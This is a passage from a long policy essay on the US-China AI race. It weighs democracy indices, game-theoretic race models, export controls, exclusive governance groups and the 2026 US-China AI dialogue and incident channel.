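Some political scientists doubt that expert ratings can measure these changes. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), used more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that modern leaders weaken courts and the press while still holding elections, so counts of election results miss much of the damage. They also tested their experts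 for growing pessimism and found little sign of it.

This argument is mostly about global averages, so it does not refute the downgrade of the United States. Little and Meng's doubts are still a reason for caution about a 24% fall in a single year, especially since many of the experts who rate the country work at universities that the Trump administration has targeted. Both indices rate the United States far above China, which scored 9 out of 100 in Freedom House's 2025 edition.

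### What a lower score means for the comparative claim

Hungary fits the comparative claim's prediction that a country whose checks weaken will use AI more repressively. V-Dem had classed it as an electoral autocracy for years before March 2025, when its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Digital rights groups argued that the law violated the EU's AI Act, whose ban had taken effect the month before.

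Despite the technology, more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police announced they would not fine them. In April 2026 voters removed the government that had passed the law, so an election still worked as a check in a country that V-Dem no longer considered a democracy.

The American evidence is more mixed. The NSA's mass collection of data and the worst known misuse of Section 702 date from years when V-Dem considered the United States a liberal democracy, which suggests that the indices measure little of what intelligence agencies do in secret. The courts were also still working despite the country's lower score. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic in the same month that V-Dem published its downgrade, and the administration obeyed her.

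Using V-Dem's 2026 rating of the United States to explain the government's treatment of Anthropic could also be circular. V-Dem's experts judge how far a government respects its courts, its legislature and its critics, and they may count that treatment against the United States. A lower score would then partly reflect the treatment it was meant to explain.

Democracy scores are more useful for deciding which checks to examine. V-Dem found that Congress's power over the president had declined more than the fairness of elections, and the Anthropic dispute followed a similar pattern. Judges intervened within weeks, though they disagreed, while Congress left the limits on military AI to the Pentagon and its suppliers. A court can stop a government from punishing a company that refuses to help with surveillance, but it usually needs a law or a constitutional right to stop the surveillance itself.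 If Congress keeps losing power, the United States could still have independent judges but few AI rules for them to enforce.

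## Whether seeking a democratic lead speeds up the race

Testing an AI model takes time, and so do the lawsuits, audits and votes that restrain a government. The strategic claim therefore depends on whether trying to stay ahead leaves democracies more time or less. Its defenders say a lead gives democracies time to be cautious, while critics say pursuing one makes both sides hurry. A mathematical model from 2013 allows for both effects.

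### How enmity makes competitors less careful

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

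Each team rates its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, where *µ* is the highest capability a team can have. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, because the team gets *s* on average from its own AI and (1 − *e*)*s* from a rival's equally safe one. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, which lowers its average payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams settle at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where the gain equals the loss, or at complete safety if the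 formula gives more than 1.

With two teams and *µ* at 1, the risk of disaster is zero at an enmity of 0.5, 33% at 0.75 and 50% at 1. Adding a third team at an enmity of 0.5 raises the risk from zero to 33%. More information can also raise the risk. At an enmity of 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 67% risk instead of 50%, because a team that can see a close rival behind it has a reason to hurry. This weakens the case that openness alone will calm a race, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

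### An illustration: careful or fast

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how enmity can change a country's decision. Suppose the country can develop AI carefully or quickly, and its rival will behave the same way whichever it chooses.

| | Careful work | Fast work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 40% | 70% |
| Chance that its own AI is safe | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that the rival's AI is safe | 80% | 80% |
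| Expected value at enmity *e* | 0.86 − 0.48*e* | 0.80 − 0.24*e* |
| Overall risk of disaster | 14% | 20% |

Careful work is worth 0.4 × 0.95 from the country's own safe success, plus 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − *e*) from the rival's, where *e* is enmity. The value of fast work is calculated the same way. Careful work is better only if enmity is below 0.25. Above that, the country prefers fast work and accepts a 20% risk of disaster instead of 14%.

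The frame matters here because it raises enmity (*e*). An official who sees a Chinese success as a commercial setback might put *e* at 0.1 and choose careful work. If a colleague persuades her that a Chinese success would mean permanent dictatorship, she might put *e* at 0.5 and choose fast work, even though the technology is the same.

High enmity may be justified. If the comparative claim is true, a safe Chinese victory could be much worse than a safe American one, and the official would be right, by her own values, to accept the extra risk. But she should recognize that if a disaster would kill everyone, an enmity of 0.5 puts a safe Chinese victory halfway between the best outcome and human extinction.

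Some people who have promoted the race also worry about this effect. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to President Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War", Transformer reported. The same year, Wang wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission. They warned that officials who could not bear to fall behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

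### The critics' case against racing

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the race narrative from an actual race and thought either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. They wanted researchers to find ways of talking about AI that would encourage collaboration.

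Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which describes the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The paper disputes the story's account of China's intentions, but Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely (extract in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The worry is that China will hear the story, believe that America is racing, and start racing too.

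Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without disputing China's intentions. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and argue that this makes racing self-defeating, partly because the losing side might attack first. They consider three reasons a rival might not attack. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might not see how advanced the leader's project was, but this is unlikely because a project that large would be visible in its energy use and supply chains. Or it might think it could still win, but then the contest would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

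Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the risk of war. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless, though it might do so if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. So the risk of attack is probably a weaker objection to seeking a lead of ordinary size than the pressure on safety.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this pressure with an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance of China building one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. A state that reasons this way has an enmity of 1, because it treats even a safe Chinese success as equivalent to losing control.

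Katzke and Futerman think informed governments would see that even winning the race is dangerous. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A trust dilemma can therefore end in restraint if each side can check that the other is holding back.

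Extending the earlier illustration shows that enmity can determine whether restraint is stable. Suppose the rival can also choose between careful work, which is 95% safe, and fast work, which is 80% safe. The first country wins 70% of the time if both are careful and 90% if it alone works fast, with its other chances as before. If both have an enmity of 0.3, each does best by copying the other, so they can settle on either careful work, with a 5% risk of disaster, or fast work, with a 20% risk. Above an enmity of about 0.32, the weaker country prefers fast work even if its opponent is careful. The stronger one then speeds up too, although both would be better off if both stayed careful. Katzke and Futerman's hope for cooperation is therefore most realistic if enmity is low or if an agreement penalizes cheating enough to make it unattractive.

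*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, considers the narrower question of whether to remove safety rules to go faster. Abiri says this makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation substantially slows innovation, and going faster makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions because performance gaps between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies, and oversight keeps more people from getting help with bioweapons.

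The first of Abiri's three arguments needs more support. The evidence for a shrinking gap dates from early 2025 or before, and a 2% difference on tests doesn't show how many months one country is behind. The argument also weakens the case for alarm about China, because if leads disappear in months, a Chinese lead would too. The second argument relies partly on environmental rules, which Abiri credits with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But a rule that made every company wait before training a new model would slow development by design, so its defenders should argue that the delay is worth it.

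Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add that a race may not have fully begun, because American policy has been inconsistent. A government determined to beat China would hardly keep loosening its controls on advanced chips. They recommend that the United States develop methods for keeping AI under control and share them, even with China, as it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the first illustration, when a country works carefully, 12 of the 14 percentage points of risk come from its rival's AI, so it has a strong interest in making that AI safer too.

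### Two governments and two publics on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed competitively with much less computing power than people had assumed it would need. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the following months: the US government, Chinese state media, and users of the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

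The groups interpreted Nvidia's chips differently. American officials saw them as a chokepoint that was being bypassed, which justified tighter export controls. Xinhuanet, a Chinese state news site, described a failed blockade. Reddit users focused mostly on the sharp fall in Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model but noted that the company still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

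Liu and Widder think talk of a race sustains itself. Officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, and then cite the results as proof that the race is real. American officials responded to a model that needed less computing power by calling for more energy and faster construction of data centres.

This is good evidence that the two governments drew opposite lessons from one event, and that many people outside government cared about something else. It is much weaker evidence for Liu and Widder's conclusion that the race is not simply a fact that commentators describe. Two states can compete while Redditors discuss Nvidia's shares, and users of technology forums are not typical citizens. The study also complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that Americans invented the story of a race. Chinese state media announced that R1 had put China ahead of the United States, which is also race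 language, though it doesn't prove that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence.

### Whether the race narrative changed policy

Supporters of a policy can mention China even when China is not the reason for it. Better evidence of influence comes from cases where the narrative preceded a decision and the decision-makers gave it as their reason.

The Biden administration's chip policy is the best such case. The 2021 commission warned about China and recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and some people who had worked on the subject at the commission and at think tanks later worked in the White House. In October 2022 the administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips. Axios later reported that, according to Biden's senior officials, every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding also rose from about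 $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Officials and contractors cited China as one reason for spending more, though the technology was also improving quickly.

The Trump administration has used the same narrative to support nearly opposite policies. It revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the Chinese model showed that Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. Sacks also argued that America would win if the world ran on its technology, which meant selling more chips abroad. The same belief in a race can evidently lead to different policies, because it makes almost any policy easier to justify if someone can describe that policy as a way of winning.

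The argument doesn't always succeed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A technology lobbyist said that differing state rules would slow America in its race with China, and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. The ban did not become law. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match people at most cognitive tasks. That December, Katzke and Futerman noted that the idea had not yet had much effect on policy.

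The narrative may also weaken people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, though one remark can't show how Chinese policy changed.

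### Whether China seeks superintelligence

China wants to lead in AI, and its government said in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader by 2030. But people disagree about whether it is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does.

China's published plans suggest different priorities. The AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national strategy for AI, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. It focuses on using AI in industry, boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The publication Transformer, which describes both documents, also found no concerted government effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI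 would probably require.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that it is now Alibaba's main objective. But these companies have had far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think AI must first learn to act in the physical world.

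Public plans can't rule out a secret programme, and they reveal little about what Beijing would do if its position improved. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on scale. If so, China may be holding back partly because export controls are working. A supporter of the controls could then argue that removing them would start the race that critics say doesn't exist. The evidence is a reason not to treat a Chinese sprint to superintelligence as an established fact, but it doesn't show that China would decline to build such a system if it could.

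### The reply that a lead makes caution possible

Defenders of the strategic claim say that the rivalry would exist however it was described. China published its AI plan in 2017, before most of the American rhetoric, and its companies would try to catch up with OpenAI even if nobody in Washington mentioned democracy. On this view, the important questions are who leads and what they do with the lead.

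The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" some of its advantage to make AI safe, and then negotiate a safety regime from a strong position. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When everyone knows each team's capability, the second-placed team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower by more than the capability gap between them. It will do so only if it prefers winning dangerously to letting the leader succeed. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to complete safety.

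A larger lead is safer if enmity stays the same, but the way a democracy seeks its lead may increase enmity. The enmity of the team behind limits the leader here, because that team decides whether to gamble. Suppose the United States increases its lead from 0.3 to 0.4, but China's enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because American leaders talk about military domination. The level of safety America can maintain then falls from 60% to 50%. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's 2024 essay called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority", which is unlikely to reassure Chinese generals.

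Going faster can reduce the risk of disaster if the faster country is careful enough. In the first illustration, if fast work were 90% safe instead of 80%, the overall risk would be 13%, slightly below the 14% from careful work, because the country would beat its less careful rival more often. Anthropic's evidence that Chinese companies have weaker safeguards supports this kind of argument. The argument works only if going faster reduces the leader's safety just slightly, and it assumes that the rival doesn't respond by taking more risks.

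People who expect AI to improve itself have a further reason to want a lead, since even a small one might compound until nobody could catch up. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". Others mostly agree that AI could advance this quickly but expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. Which country builds superintelligence first matters enormously if developers can control it, but hardly at all if they can't, in which case a lead is useful only if it helps everyone stop in time.

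Others doubt that the lead would last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* observes that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price, and concludes that the advantage will go to whoever uses AI best. That is a good argument against expecting one winner as long as progress continues at an ordinary pace, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI took over the research.

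Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

### The slowdown proposal as a test

Amodei's September 2026 call for companies to slow the improvement of their models tested that assumption. By the usual estimates, the United States was ahead, and a leading AI company was saying the danger had become serious enough to justify giving up some speed.

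Trump responded by presenting the lead as something to protect. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he declared, adding that America was leading China "and all others" and would stay ahead. Other opponents called the proposal a gift to China. Trump treated being ahead as a reason to keep going, but if the purpose of a lead is to allow time for caution, it is a reason to consider slowing down. Amodei also invoked China, but to argue for a limit on how far democracies should slow down.

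The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its signatories were the chip maker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The companies committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord set no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In November Anthropic added its voluntary 14-day wait.

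In the first two months, the American lead allowed time for audits and for some voluntary delay by one company, but there was no common limit on speed. This counts against the prediction that governments will use a lead for safety, though not decisively, because two months is a short time to pass a law. It also doesn't show that the companies would have agreed to slow down if nobody had mentioned China.

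Gan's economic model suggests that commercial competition alone might be enough to make AI companies race. Three companies compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe, so each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a shared limit on the computing power each may use to make models more capable, they take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%.

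The exact figures deserve little weight because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce a race that fast. When the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the commercial contest explains less of the difference between racing and coordination. But competition between American companies for the same customers is enough to produce a race in the model, even without a foreign rival or hostility between governments.

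In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Its audits could still make development safer. If every company had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety research, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, a large improvement but much less than the common rule achieves. Restraint by one company also does much less than a rule for all, because its competitors slow down only partly.

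If this account is roughly right, the frame can make the race more dangerous even if it didn't start it, because it gives companies and politicians a reason to reject the common rule that would slow the race down. Yet a rule for American companies would not need China's agreement until China had caught up. Anyone who opposes even a short delay because of China should be able to say how long the American lead is and how much of it they would ever be willing to give up.

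## Who is left out, and what exclusion achieves

A rule binding every leading AI developer would eventually need China's agreement. Yet most of the groups where governments discuss such rules meet without China, often on the grounds that members should share democratic values.

Many countries are more excluded than China. In September 2024, a United Nations advisory body examined seven recent non-UN agreements and initiatives on AI. The G7 countries had joined all seven, China had joined two, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none.

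### Four groups and their entry rules

The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 members. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented it as a way for democracies to respond to China's use of technology against civil liberties. Members had to support the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. But China had endorsed principles drawn from the same text through the G20 in 2019, so this requirement did not keep it out.

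The G7 started its Hiroshima process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In 2024 Japan added a Friends Group for governments that support the process, and 49 countries and regions joined at the start.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The Council's members can sign, as can the EU and the 11 non-member states that helped draft it, including the United States, Japan and Israel. Once the treaty is in force, any other country can join only if it is invited and every party consents.

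Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, covers supply chains for chips, minerals and energy. The department seeks trusted partners that will reduce their dependence on hostile suppliers, and does not require them to be democracies. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel were among the early signatories. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed in January 2026, and India signed in February.

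| Group | Ground for entry | Examples of autocracies (by V-Dem's categories) that belong or may join |
|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Support for the OECD's AI principles | India, Serbia, Singapore, Turkey |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | Support for the G7 process | Laos, UAE |
| Council of Europe treaty | Council membership or a part in the drafting | Azerbaijan, Turkey |
| Pax Silica | Trust and a place in the supply chain | India, Qatar, Singapore, UAE |

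None of the four is limited to democracies. Freedom House scored Azerbaijan 7 out of 100 and China 9 in its 2024 edition, yet Azerbaijan can sign a treaty on AI and democracy at any time.

### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Other Conservative MPs agreed. Weeks earlier, the public had learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China.

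Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He argued that a summit on the dangers of frontier AI needed to include the countries building it, and he did not dispute what Truss said about the Chinese government.

China sent a vice-minister to Britain's AI Safety Summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. The non-binding declaration recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain included China in this general statement but excluded it from the practical work on the second day, when a smaller group of governments discussed with AI companies how to test new models before release.

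Countries at later summits did not divide by regime type either. At Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. At Paris in February 2025, China, France and India signed a declaration that the United States and Britain refused.

### Chips for the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the UAE are absolute monarchies, and V-Dem classifies both as closed autocracies. In Freedom House's 2024 report, Saudi Arabia scored 8, one point below China, and the UAE scored 18.

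During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies operating there. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, made its own deals with Nvidia and AMD. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

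About two weeks after launching a programme to offer countries "democratic AI rails", OpenAI announced that its first partner was the UAE, which is not a democracy.

Backers of the deals gave three main reasons. David Sacks argued that if Washington refused the Gulf states, they would buy from Huawei. He thought smuggling was a manageable risk because the chips come in racks that weigh about two tons and that an inspector can count. Officials also pointed to the money and energy the Gulf could supply, including Emirati investment in American data centres.

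These are reasonable arguments for limiting China's influence in two rich countries, but they have nothing to do with how the Emirati government treats its critics. It has held the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor since 2017, and before his arrest someone tried to infect his phone with spyware. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company had to remove Huawei's equipment, but nobody asked its government to hold elections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used much the same reasoning as the argument about Huawei to support selling chips to China itself, a conclusion most supporters of export controls would dislike.

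A defender of the strategic claim can answer that American companies would run most of the machines under American law, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi need not be under Emirati control. That is true of the chips Microsoft or Oracle control but not of G42's share, and the host government could still seize the building.

Amodei has been more cautious about the Gulf than Altman. But in a memo to staff that *Wired* obtained in July 2025, he wrote that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment and conceded that some of the returns would enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the company that September.

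### What predicts inclusion

The best cases for testing whether regime type explains membership in Pax Silica are autocracies friendly with Washington and democracies that are not. Qatar and the UAE are autocracies that host American forces, and both are members. India was outside the group in December 2025 but had joined by late February 2026. V-Dem had rated India an electoral autocracy since 2021, and the change that winter was a trade deal with the United States.

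The chip rules that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 gave 18 allies almost unlimited access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. Switzerland, Brazil and South Africa, all democracies, were capped along with Saudi Arabia. Poland and Portugal were too, although both are in NATO, so neither democracy nor alliance fully explains the list. The Trump administration scrapped the rules in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and negotiated with governments one by one.

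Alignment with Washington predicts inclusion in chip sales and US-led groups better than democracy does. This judgement is based on a small number of cases and is partly circular, because joining Pax Silica is itself a sign of alignment. The American bases in the Gulf, however, are evidence of alignment that doesn't depend on membership. It also matters whether a country has money, minerals or a chip industry to offer.

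The finding weakens the frame as a description of policy. A coalition that includes Qatar and leaves out Brazil may serve American interests well, but its members' elections and courts cannot be the reason to trust it with AI. The finding does not affect the comparative claim, because institutional checks could matter a great deal even if American officials ignored them when choosing partners.

### What export controls have done

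Export controls exclude a country from technology rather than from meetings. The United States has used them against Chinese AI for two reasons, with different results.

In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to the camera maker Hikvision, the facial-recognition company SenseTime and others, citing human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 81 billion in 2021, largely because most of its customers were in China. The company might have grown faster without the restrictions, but they did not stop it from selling cameras.

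The controls on advanced chips that began in October 2022 have had a bigger effect. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese AI companies who name the shortage of computing power as a main constraint and blame the controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". China also cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, and lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits. According to a study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington closed the remaining gaps in the controls.

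Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, but the Chinese executives have less reason to praise American policy. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip ban troubled him more than money did. It is still hard to say how much of China's remaining lag comes from the controls, because its AI companies also have much less capital.

The main objection is that controls push China to build its own industry. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), the Brazilian social scientist Edemilson Paraná describes a loop in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. This can happen even if neither government wants escalation. The article appeared in *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine that was unlikely to print a defence of the controls, though Paraná does accept that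 the rivalry is real.

There is some evidence for the loop. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero, and by then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the weaker chips that Washington still allowed. But Anthropic points out that China launched its big domestic chip programmes years before the controls, and sees little sign that those programmes will soon challenge the American lead.

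Washington added curbs on AI chips in the autumn of 2026, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the threats to better relations. The controls have probably slowed the training of Chinese frontier models. They are much less likely to protect Chinese citizens from surveillance, since police cameras and databases don't need the newest chips.

### Small groups and large ones

Supporters of exclusion argue that governments with similar values can agree on more. The G7 took about five months to produce its code of conduct, and the Council of Europe wrote a binding treaty. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China, but it was not binding and did not cover military uses.

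Authoritarian members can also try to weaken protections. Russia proposed the UN's cybercrime convention, and in the final negotiations in August 2024 Iran forced votes to delete several human rights safeguards, all of which it lost heavily. Human rights groups still criticised the treaty because it helps governments gather electronic evidence for one another on a wide range of crimes. The episode supports the worry about authoritarian members, but it also suggests that democracies can defend a treaty's safeguards if they stay in the negotiations.

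Democracies can weaken an AI treaty without pressure from authoritarian states. During the Council of Europe's negotiations, the United States pushed to let states exclude private companies. The final treaty lets each party choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to companies or to address them through "other appropriate measures". It also exempts national security.

A stronger argument for exclusion is that some promises cannot be verified. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A secret training run might be harder to detect than a hack, because no victim would be looking for it.

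The first argument against excluding China is that safety rules it takes no part in don't bind the models its companies develop and use at home. Rules tied to market access fill some of this gap. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to Chinese companies that sell in Europe, even though China had no vote on it. But Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone, anywhere, can download those and remove the safeguards. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private, which would reduce the problem without solving it.

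Critics also warn that excluded states build rival bodies. China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 that opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups", and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Exclusion gave Beijing a good argument for both, but it may not have caused either. China announced the initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, to which it had already been invited, and a government that wants to lead in AI has its own reasons to found an organisation.

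Excluding authoritarian governments makes most sense for rules about rights, because they have an interest in keeping those rules weak, and less sense for rules about accidents that would harm both sides.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments have talked about such dangers before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials made a case for the talks that does not depend on trusting China. They argued that the talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

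On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted the discussion as the first AI dialogue and as part of the regular trade talks.

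Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the result. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the American account, a White House fact sheet. The Chinese account is in *Urgent* (2026), a four-paragraph report from Xinhua, the state news agency.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI to exchange views on risks and benefits |
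| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A communication channel between the two countries for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Continues to say "artificial intelligence" |

The two accounts differ only about the name. According to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a Chinese news report, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, which falls short of agreeing to use it.

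Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the agreement left unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what a warning would contain. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups created there.

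The November follow-up produced few specifics. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that the two countries "are establishing" the warning channel, as paraphrased in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The agenda would include how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the November round had not yet taken place, and the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

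Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

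China and the United States agreed to talk and to build a channel, but by late November they had not publicly shown that the channel worked. The agreement is still useful evidence that different political systems need not prevent a deal. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that Xi spoke openly during the September visit of the two countries' different "social systems and development paths". Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, because each feared an accidental war more than it disliked the other's form of government.

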